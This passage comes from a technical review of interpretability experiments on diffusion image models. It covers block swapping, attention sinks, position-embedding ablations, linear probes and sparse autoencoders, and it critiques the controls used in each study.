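The number of blocks that must be swapped to remove a style also varies by artist. PixArt-α could recognisably imitate 156 artists, as measured with CSD, an encoder that compares styles. Of these styles, 109 were still recognisable after a swap in the top two blocks, 32 after four blocks, and none after twelve. The next table gives the average similarity to each artist's style.

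| Artist | No swap | 4 blocks | 8 blocks | 14 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Caulfield | 0.901 | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.734 |
| James Turrell | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.744 | 0.733 |
| Pablo Picasso | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| Claude Monet | 0.853 | 0.828 | 0.802 | 0.773 |
| Vincent van Gogh | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.798 | 0.753 |

For Caulfield, the first four blocks account for 73% of the total drop over 14 blocks. For van Gogh, they account for 21%.

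Zarei and colleagues suggest that simple, abstract styles need few blocks and detailed, textured ones need many. To test this, they gave GPT-4o lists of artists grouped by the number of blocks their styles needed and asked whether the groups matched known features of the styles. This is a weak test, because a language model can find a plausible pattern in almost any grouping of famous names. Ratings of how detailed each artist's work is, made without knowledge of the block counts, would be much stronger evidence.

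The replacement prompt, "a painting", could matter here too. A generic painting probably has visible brushstrokes and looks more like a Monet than a Caulfield, which has flat colours and black outlines. If so, the similarity to Monet would stay higher whichever blocks received the replacement.

### Comparing the chosen blocks with random ones

A claim about particular blocks needs a comparison with random blocks. If swapping the prompt in six chosen blocks removes a style, swapping it in six random blocks might remove much of that style too. When Li and colleagues strengthened the text in FLUX, doing so in random blocks produced much of the gain in colour.

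Zarei and colleagues compared their six top-ranked blocks in PixArt-α with the best of all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks (counting windows that wrap around from the end to the start). The best window lowered the CSD score by 0.0812. The top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.0700, or 86% as much, and finding them took about one twenty-eighth of the computation. The ranking is therefore a useful shortcut, but it didn't find the most influential set. It could have picked any six blocks, adjacent or not, and its choice still did slightly worse than the best window.

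The paper doesn't report how an average window performed, although the researchers had already generated the pictures needed to work this out. If the average drop was 0.02, the top-ranked window had an unusually large effect, but if it was 0.06, almost any six blocks would have worked about as well.

LocoGen compares all windows of adjacent layers with each other, but not with sets of scattered layers. The search for the layers that control written words compares every layer individually, so a comparison with random sets is unnecessary for DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3, where one layer stood out.

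For larger sets of blocks, a researcher can draw 99 random sets of the same size and swap the prompt in each. If the chosen blocks were no better than random, they would have a 1% chance of outperforming all 99 sets. The random sets should resemble the chosen one in depth and, in FLUX, in the number of double-stream and single-stream blocks. Otherwise the chosen set may do better only because it contains more early blocks.

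Fine-tuning experiments need the same control. Zarei and colleagues removed artists' styles from PixArt-α by retraining only the top five of its 28 blocks. This worked about as well as retraining the whole model, did less harm to other styles, and used about 30% less memory. But retraining any five blocks changes fewer weights than retraining all 28, which could explain the lower memory use and the smaller side effects. Retraining five random blocks would show how much the choice of blocks mattered.

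## Attention patterns, activation changes and position signals

Bypassing blocks and swapping prompts both require generating new pictures for every block. Recording what the blocks do in an ordinary run takes much less computation, because one run of FLUX gives measurements for all 57 blocks at every step. Researchers mostly record where attention goes and how much each block changes its input. These recordings can suggest what a layer does, but an intervention is needed to show whether the picture depends on the recorded activity.

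### Attention maps

An attention map for the word "dog" shows what share of its attention each image token gives to that word in one layer at one step. Arranged as a 64 × 64 grid, the shares often form a bright patch where the dog is, but the patch alone doesn't establish that this layer determines the dog's position.

The patch of high attention may instead appear because the image tokens there already look like a dog and so match the word better, in which case the patch is a result of the dog and not its cause. Each image token's attention shares must also add up to one, so they are spread over the available tokens even in a layer that adds nothing useful. The shares also leave out the size of the value that each token passes on, which is why Zarei and colleagues ranked blocks by attention contribution.

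Wei and colleagues used a map to guide an intervention. While adding an object to a picture, they took the map for the object's word at an early step and kept the largest connected area above a threshold of 0.3. They then restarted from the same seed, this time keeping material from the original picture out of that area. A score for how well the change in the picture matches the change in the text rose from 0.089 to 0.202. The area was useful, but freeing any area of that size might also have helped. Repeating the edit with an area of the same size in the wrong place would show how much the location mattered.

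### The most-attended tokens

Attention mass is the average share of attention that token $j$ receives from all $N$ tokens in the sequence:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{i,j}$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the share that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The masses of all tokens add up to one, so the average is $1/N$. Wu and Summa measured attention mass in three of the 24 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.

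| Layer | Most-attended token | Top five together, from first to last step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9% | 11% to 24% |
| 12 | 9.5% | 31% to 42% |
| 18 | 5.1% | 19% to 29% |

The sequence has more than 4,200 tokens, so the average token receives less than 0.024% of the attention. The top token in layer 12 receives about 400 times that average. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. In language models, the sink is often the first token, and removing it can damage the output.

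Almost all the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 were text tokens (47,999 of 48,000 records). Wu and Summa acknowledge that this partly follows from the definition of a sink. More than 90% of the tokens in the sequence are image tokens, and while each of them may attend to a different part of the picture, they can all attend to the same word.

Wu and Summa also report that the sinks almost never fall on the first position in the sequence, and contrast this with language models. The sinks lie roughly between positions 4,016 and 4,231, which they describe as mostly early text positions. The text therefore seems to follow the image tokens, so the first position belongs to a corner of the picture. This makes the contrast weaker than it sounds, because the first text token could still be a sink, as in a language model. Wu and Summa do not identify which text tokens are sinks.

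### Suppressing the sinks

To test whether the model depends on its sinks, Wu and Summa found the most-attended token separately for each head and each of the 20 steps, and subtracted 10,000 from its comparison scores before the softmax. This cut the token's share of attention to practically zero and redistributed it among the other tokens. As a check, they ran the modified code with the suppression switched off, and the pictures were pixel-for-pixel identical to the originals.

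The table gives the average changes on 553 prompts. HPS-v2 is a preference model.

| Suppressed in each head | CLIP-T | HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| 1 token in layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| 5 tokens in layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

The pictures changed visibly, but they matched their prompts about as well as before. All three changes in CLIP-T are within the equivalence margin of 0.002, though only the interval for the first lies clearly inside it. In SDXL, suppressing sinks in the middle block gave the same result on 100 prompts.

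This is good evidence that text alignment, as CLIP measures it, doesn't depend on the top token in the tested layers. It doesn't rule out compensation by other layers, because at least 21 of the 24 could still attend to their sinks. The prompts come from GenEval, but Wu and Summa didn't use its detector to score the pictures, so errors such as swapped colours may have gone unnoticed.

The paper's other main result is that suppressing a sink changes pictures about six times as much as suppressing a random token. A separate test on 64 prompts masked the same token in every head of layer 12, and LPIPS was 0.347 for the sink and 0.053 for a random token. With five tokens masked, LPIPS was 0.436 for sinks and 0.104 for random tokens, a ratio of about four.

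The abstract presents the preserved alignment and the sixfold change together, but they come from different interventions. The sixfold change came from a stronger kind of masking, for which Wu and Summa measured a CLIP-T interval of −0.003 to +0.002. That interval extends beyond the equivalence margin, so they haven't shown that alignment stays equivalent under this masking.

The random control is also weak. Both conditions mask one token, but if the random token comes from the whole sequence, it is nearly always an image token with about 0.02% of the attention. The sink has nearly 10%, so it is unsurprising that masking it causes a larger change. A fairer control would mask enough other text tokens to remove the same amount of attention.

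Suppressing more tokens eventually lowered preference scores. Suppressing ten sinks reduced HPS-v2 by 0.005 more than suppressing ten random tokens, and the difference grew to 0.020 with fifty of each. The sinks may therefore carry something that affects how good a picture looks, even if it doesn't change the CLIP-T score.

In FLUX.1, sinks recur at fixed positions. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) names positions 7 and 4544. If the sequence starts with 512 text tokens and positions are numbered from 0, position 7 is the eighth text token, regardless of the prompt, and position 4544 is the bottom-left patch of the picture. Neither position has an obvious link to the picture's subject.

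The same paper trained one extra token without content, called a register, while keeping the rest of the model frozen. With the register, position 7 was the top sink in 12.44% of cases, down from 12.95%, so the register took over very little of that position's role. The GenEval score rose from 67.14 to 68.85. This gain may not come from moving attention away from the sinks, because a trained token can also improve pictures in other ways.

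### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

Sinks appear to matter much more in another study. Qwen-Image's text encoder is a chat model, so the pipeline wraps each prompt in a fixed template that marks the turns of a conversation. After encoding, the pipeline discards the part before the prompt but keeps five tokens after it: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

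Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that these five tokens received 76% of the attention from the image to the text on the 553 GenEval prompts. Their share fell to 29% on much longer prompts, because these had ten times as many prompt tokens, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention as each prompt token. In FLUX.2, which also uses a chat template, the template tokens received 92% on the GenEval prompts.

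The template tokens come after the prompt, so the encoder could have stored a summary of the prompt in them. To check this, Li, Li and colleagues replaced the template tokens' vectors with an average over 100 prompts. On 40 other prompts, the median similarity between the new and original pictures was 0.99. A few pictures changed drastically, though classifier-free guidance largely prevented this. The template tokens therefore contain little information about the particular prompt when they enter the denoising network.

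The next experiments examined what happens inside the network, mostly using the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" on a version of Qwen-Image distilled to two steps and run for only one. The researchers stopped the template tokens from attending to certain other tokens, starting in the first block and adding one block at a time.

- When the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, the picture still showed an apple.
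- When they couldn't attend to the image tokens, the apple disappeared once the restriction covered the first two blocks.

From this, Li, Li and colleagues infer that the first block writes information about the object into the image tokens, the template tokens pick it up from there in the second block, and later blocks read it back from the template tokens.

In an experiment reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers copied the template tokens' queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run. The picture changed drastically after swaps in only some of the blocks, and a banana never appeared. Instead, the picture drifted towards what the model draws for an empty prompt, usually a portrait of a person. Similarly, disturbing Quirke's arithmetic head did damage, but transplanting its activation didn't transfer the operation. So the apple depends on the template tokens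 working normally, but they don't determine on their own which object appears. According to the appendix, the prompt tokens and especially the image tokens also carry part of the object's identity.

The researchers did turn the apple into a banana by copying whole attention heads, starting with those that attend least to the prompt. Copying about 18% of the model's 1,440 heads was enough. But copying whole heads also copied the image tokens' activations, which could have contained the information about the banana.

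They also removed 288 heads during the last 80% of steps and measured the GenEval score.

| Heads removed | GenEval |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Those attending most to the prompt | 75.5 |
| Those attending most to template tokens | 69.6 |
| Random | 51.3 |

The paper emphasises that heads attending to template tokens matter more than heads attending to the prompt. But both groups matter far less than randomly chosen heads, so strong attention to either kind of text is a poor sign that a head is important in the steps tested. The test excludes the first 20% of steps, when the model reportedly determines what the object is.

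### Comparing the two results

"Sinks are unnecessary for alignment" and "sinks maintain the object" sound contradictory, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Wu and Summa | Li, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL | Mainly Qwen-Image |
| Tokens | The most-attended tokens, chosen anew for each head and step | Five fixed template tokens |
| Intervention | Other tokens can't attend to the sink, in one or three layers | The template tokens can't attend to the image, from the first block on |
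| Outcome | Average text alignment, preference and distance from the original | Whether the apple is still there |
| Size | 553 prompts | A few pairs of prompts |

The choice of outcome alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because CLIP-T would almost certainly fall if suppressing sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 regularly erased the requested object. More plausibly, the results differ because Wu and Summa left most layers intact and because the two models work differently. Stable Diffusion 3's text encoders, CLIP and T5, don't use a chat template, so it has no direct counterpart to the five tokens, although its text includes other fixed markers.

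To settle the question, a researcher could stop the image tokens in both models from attending to the sinks in every layer, then use a detector to check whether the requested objects appear. Until someone runs this test, neither result should be assumed to hold for the other model.

### Blocking one direction of attention

Joint attention has four quadrants: text attending to text, text to image, image to text, and image to image. *QK-Edit* (2026), a paper on image and video editing, set each quadrant to zero in FLUX and compared the pictures.

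| Quadrant set to zero | Reported role or result |
|---|---|
| Text attends to text | Relates the words of the prompt to each other |
| Text attends to image | Negligible change |
| Image attends to text | FLUX fails to produce a proper image |
| Image attends to image | Determines the layout |

The evidence is one figure with example pictures. The paper gives no scores and doesn't specify the number of prompts or whether the zeros go in before or after the softmax. As with the muted text vectors, a zero before the softmax leaves some attention in place, spread evenly over the blocked tokens, whereas a zero after it removes the connection. A "negligible" change could therefore mean that the model works without the connection, or that it only needs a rough average of it.

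The second row is hard to reconcile with the template-token study. Stopping just five text tokens from attending to the image erased the apple in Qwen-Image, but cutting that connection for all text tokens in FLUX.1 reportedly makes hardly any difference. Both can be true if Qwen-Image maintains the object through its text tokens and FLUX.1 doesn't. But treating this quadrant as unimportant is also convenient for *QK-Edit*'s editing method, which replaces the image tokens' queries and keys and so inevitably alters how text attends to the image as well.

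The quadrant test also covers the whole network. To learn about individual layers, a researcher would have to block one quadrant in one layer at a time, which would be a useful addition to bypassing the whole block.

### How much each block changes its input

Attention shows where a layer takes information from. Angular distance measures how far a block turns a token's vector away from its previous direction:

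$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{x_{\text{in}}\cdot x_{\text{out}}}{\lVert x_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right)$$

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction, 0.5 means they are at right angles, and 1 means they point in opposite directions. The measure does not capture changes in length, so a block that doubles a vector scores 0. For a given update, the distance also depends on the length of the input. An update at right angles to the input and one tenth as long gives a distance of about 0.032. If the input is ten times longer, the same update gives about 0.003.

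Carter (2024) applied the measure to the 38 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in *Layer-wise Analysis of SD3.5 Large*. He took 50,000 pictures with three captions each, added noise at levels drawn evenly from the whole range, and ran the model once for each of 174,008 samples. Block 0 changed both text and image vectors strongly. Among the later blocks, block 31 changed the text vectors most, and block 35 changed the image vectors most. Block 7 changed almost nothing.

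Carter also describes "task islands", in which blocks 19 to 31 mainly change the text and blocks 33 to 37 mainly change the image. Many blocks changed the text more at high noise than at low noise. A few, such as blocks 2 and 13, changed the image most at the highest and lowest noise levels, which might mean they do different work early and late in a run.

He is sceptical of such explanations and warns that theories about layers tend to get "conspiratorial". He imagines a layer that gives a character rainbow-coloured hair. It would change only a few patches, so its average distance would be tiny, but the picture would be wrong without it. He suggests that block 7 may similarly be needed for some kind of text missing from his data, but he didn't remove any blocks to test this.

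His published code raises a more basic problem. It compares `xs[i][:, -1, :]` with the same slice of the next set of activations. If the activations have the usual layout of samples, tokens and features, the index −1 selects only the last token. He took the function from work on language models, where using the last token makes sense because the model predicts the next word from it. In an image model, the last image token is the bottom-right patch, one of 4,096 in a 1024 × 1024 pixel image, and the last text token is often padding after a short caption.

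So the published code doesn't measure the whole image. The results may still reflect a typical patch, since random crops put all kinds of content in the corner. But the average leaves out any change confined to the centre, including most rainbow hair. Corners may also be unusual, as the sink in the bottom-left patch of FLUX suggests. Calculating the distance for every token and reporting both the average and the spread would fix this.

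Even a corrected measurement would only identify candidate blocks. In a sweep of the same model, *TexTailor* found that it was most sensitive to removing blocks near the two ends, which fits the large changes at blocks 0 and 35. Bypassing block 7 to see whether the picture stays the same would be more informative.

### Removing position from one layer

Attention compares tokens by content, but FLUX also gives every layer information about where tokens are. It does this with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates pairs of features in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the comparison between a query at $m$ and a key at $n$ is

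$$(R_m q)^{\top}(R_n k) = q^{\top} R_{n-m}\, k$$

so it depends on the content of $q$ and $k$ and on the distance between them. In FLUX, image tokens have a row and a column from 0 to 63, and all text tokens have position zero.

Wei and colleagues used this to find out which layers rely on position. They regenerated their 250 reference pictures (50 prompts with five seeds each) while altering the rotation of the image keys in each of FLUX.1-dev's 57 layers, one layer at a time. They either removed the rotation, which is equivalent to putting every key at position (0,0), or shifted it, for example by 10 rows and 10 columns. The queries kept their normal rotation. They took a low PSNR between the new and original pictures to mean that the layer relies on position, and a high PSNR to mean that it relies on content.

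Changing the position codes in layer 2 had the largest effect. Removing the codes badly degraded the pictures, and shifting the codes produced stripes. Changing them in layer 0 had the smallest effect, leaving the pictures nearly identical to the originals. The effect showed no simple trend with depth across the other layers. Wei and colleagues selected the following layers for their editing method.

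| Label | Layers |
|---|---|
| Most position-dependent | 1, 2, 4, 26, 30, 54, 55 |
| More content-dependent | 0, 7, 8, 9, 10, 18, 25, 28, 37, 42, 45, 50, 56 |

The large effect in layer 2 is convincing evidence that the model uses position there. Wei and colleagues suggest that the layer matches queries to keys by absolute position, because after a shift no key is left at (0,0) for the top-left query to match. Matching by relative position explains the stripes equally well. If each query matches the key at its own position, a shift of 10 makes it match the key 10 rows higher, and queries in the top 10 rows have no match. Shifting queries and keys together would help distinguish the two explanations, since it leaves every comparison between image tokens unchanged.

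The label "content-dependent" is less well supported, because a small effect has at least three explanations. The layer may match tokens by content. Its image-to-image attention may hardly affect the picture, for instance because the image tokens mostly attend to the text. Or other layers may compensate.

A layer can be labelled "content-dependent" without comparing image content, and layer 0 may be an example. Avrahami and colleagues got pure noise when they bypassed the whole block, so the block as a whole is vital. But in the first steps, the image tokens that reach it are almost pure noise, so comparing their content can't reveal much about the picture. The block may matter because it brings the prompt into the image tokens, as Li, Li and colleagues inferred for the first block of Qwen-Image. If so, altering the positions of image keys would do little harm, and the layer would get the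 label for that reason.

Five of the 13 layers with this label (0, 18, 25, 28 and 56) are among the ten vital blocks that Avrahami and colleagues found. The simplest explanation for the other eight may be that changing almost anything about them makes little difference.

A researcher could distinguish these cases by also removing all of the layer's image-to-image attention. Suppose removing position gives an LPIPS of 0.02 in two layers, and removing all image-to-image attention gives 0.03 in the first and 0.40 in the second. Image-to-image attention then has little effect in the first layer, but the second layer uses it without relying on position, which makes that layer a candidate for matching by content. The researcher could check this by keeping the positions and replacing the content of the keys with content from another picture.

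An editing experiment by Wei and colleagues partly supports their labels. They copied keys and values from the original picture into different groups of layers for edits that change an object's shape, such as making a standing dog jump.

| Layers that received the original's keys and values | Similarity to the original | Match with the requested change |
|---|---|---|
| Content-dependent | 0.940 | 0.153 |
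| Position-dependent | 0.992 | 0.057 |
| All | 0.996 | 0.008 |

Copying into the position-dependent layers produced near-duplicates of the original, as expected if these layers take information from the same place in the picture. Copying into the content-dependent layers produced a picture of the dog jumping, as described in the new prompt. But that would also happen if those layers had little influence on the picture, because copying into them would then barely interfere with the effect of the new prompt. The comparison lacks a run with no copying and a run with 13 random layers, which would show how much of the dog's appearance passes through the chosen layers.

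## Probes: reading information out of a layer

Probes link a layer's activity to properties of the picture, which attention maps and angular distances don't do. A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen property, such as how far away each part of the scene is, from a layer's activations. If it succeeds on new pictures, the activations contain information about that property, but the layer may not have produced that information and the network may not use it.

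### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the output of block 30 of FLUX at step 10 reveals which parts of the picture belong to the main subject. The researcher generates a few hundred pictures and saves the vector $h_i$ of 3,072 features for each image token $i$. A segmentation model, which outlines objects, then marks the subject in the finished pictures. The probe predicts the probability that token $i$ belongs to the subject:

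$$\hat y_i = \sigma(w^{\top} h_i + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\hat y_i, y_i) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label, $L$ is the prediction error, and the last term discourages large probe weights. Training the probe doesn't change FLUX's own weights. For a quantity such as depth, the researcher leaves out $\sigma$. Each combination of block and step needs its own probe, so covering all of FLUX at 50 steps takes 2,850 probes.

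The probe is linear to limit how much it can compute on its own. A large network can estimate depth from an ordinary photograph, so if it could also estimate depth from a layer's activations, we would learn little about the layer.

The test tokens should come from pictures that the probe was not trained on. Neighbouring tokens in a picture have similar vectors and usually the same label, so a probe can do well on a token if it has trained on the one next to it. The probe's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. If the subject covers 20% of the picture on average, always answering "background" is right 80% of the time. Subjects tend to be near the centre, so a guess based on position alone would probably do even better.

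### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can beat these baselines by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, in work on language models. In their control task, every word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and a probe of the same kind learns to predict it. Because the labels are meaningless, accuracy above chance must come from memorisation. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

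$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In an invented example, the prompts for an image model name 200 things, half of them animals, with 50 pictures of each. The probe trains on 40 pictures of each thing and predicts "animal" or "not an animal" for the other ten.

| Activations | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the same answer) | Real | 50% |
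| Block 30 | Real | 97% |
| Block 30 | Random for each noun | 95% |
| Block 30 with random weights | Real | 93% |

The probe's accuracy is 97%, but its selectivity is only 2 points. With 3,072 features and only 200 nouns, there is almost always a set of weights that gives the nouns' average vectors whatever labels we choose, so the probe can learn each noun's label separately. Its accuracy therefore shows that block 30 distinguishes a dog from a chair, but doesn't show that the block represents what animals have in common.

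Testing on nouns that are missing from the training set solves this problem. The probe cannot predict a random label for a new noun, so its accuracy on the control task falls to 50%. If it still recognises 90% of new animals, it must be reading something that animals share.

The last row of the table shows the untrained-network baseline. The researcher gives the denoising network random weights, keeps the trained text encoders, and trains a new probe. Random layers still pass on much of their input, so the probe can read the noun from the encoded prompt. In the example, training FLUX's denoising network raised the probe's score by only 4 points over this baseline.

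### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used probes to test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model trained only on flat pictures, represents the depth of a scene. They generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 steps, and kept 617 after removing offensive, corrupted and unsuitable ones. One existing model, MiDaS, estimated the depth at each pixel, and another, TRACER, marked the most prominent object. They trained separate probes for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each step, using 246 of the pictures, and tested them on the other 371.

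For the foreground, the score is the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted area $A$ with the labelled area $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The overlap score is 1 if the areas are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. For depth, the score is the root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Activations | Foreground, step 5 | Foreground, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
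|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Image autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoising network, best result | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The autoencoder, which converts between pixels and latents, is the harder baseline to beat. At the last step, the trained network beats the untrained one by 0.55 on the foreground but the autoencoder by only 0.14. By then the latent is nearly a finished picture, and much of what the probe reads is already in the latent.

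The results at step 5 are more interesting, because the latent is still so noisy that the autoencoder's activations reveal almost nothing about the foreground. MiDaS also failed on one picture of a hotel room until step 11, while the probe showed the room's layout at step 5. However, neither the autoencoder nor MiDaS learned from noisy pictures. A fairer comparison would give MiDaS the network's own estimate of the finished picture. In the notation used for FLUX, this is

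$$\hat x_0 = z_t - t\,v_\theta(z_t, t, \text{prompt})$$

If MiDaS could recover the layout from this estimate, the probe's early success would show only that the network can already roughly predict the final picture.

### Moving an object by editing what the probe reads

Chen and colleagues then tested whether changing the decoded representation changes the picture. The test for the foreground had four steps.

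1. Shift the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically in a picture of 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Run the model again with the same prompt and seed. In each self-attention layer of the half that enlarges the latent, adjust the activations by gradient descent until the probe predicts the shifted outline. The probe's weights stay fixed.
3. Do this for the first five of the 15 steps, then let the model finish normally.
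4. Mark the object in the new picture with TRACER and compare it with the shifted outline.

Over about 1,850 trials, the median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. In a similar test for depth, changing all 16 self-attention layers during the first three steps reduced the median error relative to the shifted depth map from 1.02 to 0.63.

Moving an object to a chosen place by editing the activations is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. A random disturbance might ruin the picture, but it would be unlikely to move the object to that place. The edited activations are therefore sufficient to influence where the object appears.

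The test doesn't let us attribute the effect to a particular layer, because it changed at least nine layers at once. It also doesn't establish that the network has a general representation of "foreground". Gradient descent could have satisfied the probe by making the activations at the new location more dog-like, for example, which would also have moved the dog there.

### Attributes inherited from the prompt

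A probe can also succeed because the information was already in the prompt. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, used people's ratings of 1,000 nouns on 229 attributes. A bear, for instance, might get 5 out of 5 for "is it dangerous?" and 1 for "is it lightweight?". Each noun was the prompt for 50 pictures. Linear probes predicted the ratings from the layers of the CLIP text encoder and from the middle and the output of the U-Net at each of 50 steps.

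The average error was lowest at CLIP's last layer. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the meaning and the denoising process turns it into a picture.

Part of this result follows from the design. The ratings belong to the noun, not to the picture, so every bear is equally dangerous. Information about the noun reaches the U-Net only through CLIP, and the starting noise has nothing to do with the noun. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives

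$$I(\text{rating};\ \text{U-Net activations}) \le I(\text{rating};\ \text{CLIP output})$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The U-Net can't contain more information about the rating than CLIP gave it. It could have made that information easier for a linear probe to read, but the probes did worse there. That may be because a bear can be on the left in one picture and on the right in another, which makes it hard to recognise with fixed weights for each position.

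The probes predicted ratings for nouns outside their training set, so they couldn't succeed by memorising nouns. The study also reports a permutation test, which shuffles the ratings and checks whether the same predictions fit the shuffled ratings as well as the real ones. The test shows the predictions are better than chance, but it isn't a control task because the probe isn't retrained on the shuffled ratings.

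Two pictures generated from the same prompt can have quite different layouts, and therefore different depth maps, even though CLIP's output is the same for both. Information about the layout of a particular picture must therefore come from the seed and the denoising process. To find out what the denoising network contributes, researchers should probe for properties that vary between seeds.

### Letters and colours in FLUX

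Some properties that vary between pictures are already present in the latent. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) found that FLUX.1-dev's autoencoder arranges colours by hue, saturation and lightness, and they used this structure to predict and change colours. A probe that reads colour from a FLUX block may therefore be reading information that was already in the latent. Comparing it with a probe on the latent at the same step would show how much the earlier blocks added.

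*Does FLUX Know What It's Writing?* (Chang, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) included such a baseline. The study gave FLUX.1-Fill, a version of FLUX that fills in missing parts of a picture, images of letters on a regular grid with an empty prompt. Separate probes read the activations for the visible letters at the first denoising step to identify the letter, its font, and whether it was a capital. The letter and capital probes were tested on fonts missing from their training data, and the font probe was tested on new letters.

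Probes on the autoencoder's latents already recognised fonts and capitals well, so their success at this in the transformer isn't surprising. But probes recognised letters in new fonts only when they read the transformer's middle layers. Memorising the shapes of the training letters wouldn't be enough for this, and a linear probe can't read the information from the latents. This is good evidence that the blocks before the middle compute something about letters that holds across fonts.

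The probe doesn't show that FLUX uses this representation to write. When the model had to fill in a hidden letter, it produced the right one in 39.6% of cases in the easiest test with real words and 6.5% in the hardest, compared with 2% by chance. The letter is readable in the middle layers, but the model often fails to draw it. Also, the probe reads letters already in the picture, and drawing a new one may work differently.

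To test whether the representation matters, a researcher could edit the visible letters' activations in a middle layer until the probe's output changes from "A" to "B", without changing the pixels. If the model then filled the gap with a B instead of an A, the representation would have influenced what it wrote. The researcher should try this in several fonts, because an edit that works in only one font could be copying a letter's shape.

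### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the properties that researchers think to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels in advance. They break an activation down into a few active features from a large dictionary. For an activation $x$, the features are

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big)$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the activation.

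The method is based on the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, because only a few are relevant at any one place. The autoencoder can use only a few features for each activation, so training favors reusable ones, such as "dog" or "grass". Researchers name each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. They have applied the method to several image models, including SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL.

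Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last steps. Each activation had 1,280 dimensions, and each dictionary had 5,120 features. With 20 active features, the reconstruction captured between 57% and 63% of the variation in the middle block's activations. A property could therefore be absent from the dictionary because it was in the variation that the reconstruction missed. Some features responded to a corner or an edge of the picture regardless of what was there, which Tinaz and colleagues suspect is a by-product of the training method.

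### Which layers reveal an animal's breed

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) combined sparse autoencoders with classifiers to compare layers. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 photographs with added noise and an empty prompt. On cat and dog photographs, a classifier identified the breed with 70.0% accuracy from the bottleneck, the coarsest part of the U-Net, and 88.6% from a later block, up_ft1. They conclude that the level of detail goes from coarse to fine and back to coarse as depth increases.

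The classifier has four convolutional layers, rather than being a linear probe. These layers can combine information from different places, and the grid they work on is coarser at the bottleneck. The lower accuracy there may mean that breed is harder to extract rather than missing.

The measure for the sparse autoencoders is less convincing. Kim and colleagues took the ten pictures that activated each feature most and calculated the standard deviation of their class labels. But the labels are arbitrary numbers. A feature that responds equally to breeds 1 and 2 looks purer than one that responds equally to breeds 1 and 30, even if the second pair is more alike. There are 37 breeds in the collection, so the standard deviation of randomly chosen labels would be around

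$$\sqrt{\frac{37^2-1}{12}} \approx 10.7$$

and slightly less in groups of ten. The four layers scored between 8.59 and 9.90, so by this measure the features in all of them were only a little purer than random groups. Counting how many of the ten pictures share the commonest breed would be a better measure.

Probe accuracy also depends on the noise level. Breeds were easiest to recognise at very low noise, while accuracy on a collection of more varied objects peaked at a somewhat higher level. Noise obscures fine details such as fur, so the result for breeds may reflect the input as much as the layer. The experiments also show only what information can be read from the network when it processes an existing photograph, and don't test whether it uses that information when it generates an image.

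### Layout is easiest to read when it is hardest to change

Tinaz and colleagues used their features to predict where objects would appear in the finished picture. They labelled a feature "dog" if its active area closely matched the dogs in finished pictures. For each object in a new prompt, they marked where features with a similar meaning were active. They scored the predictions by intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and actual areas divided by their combined area.

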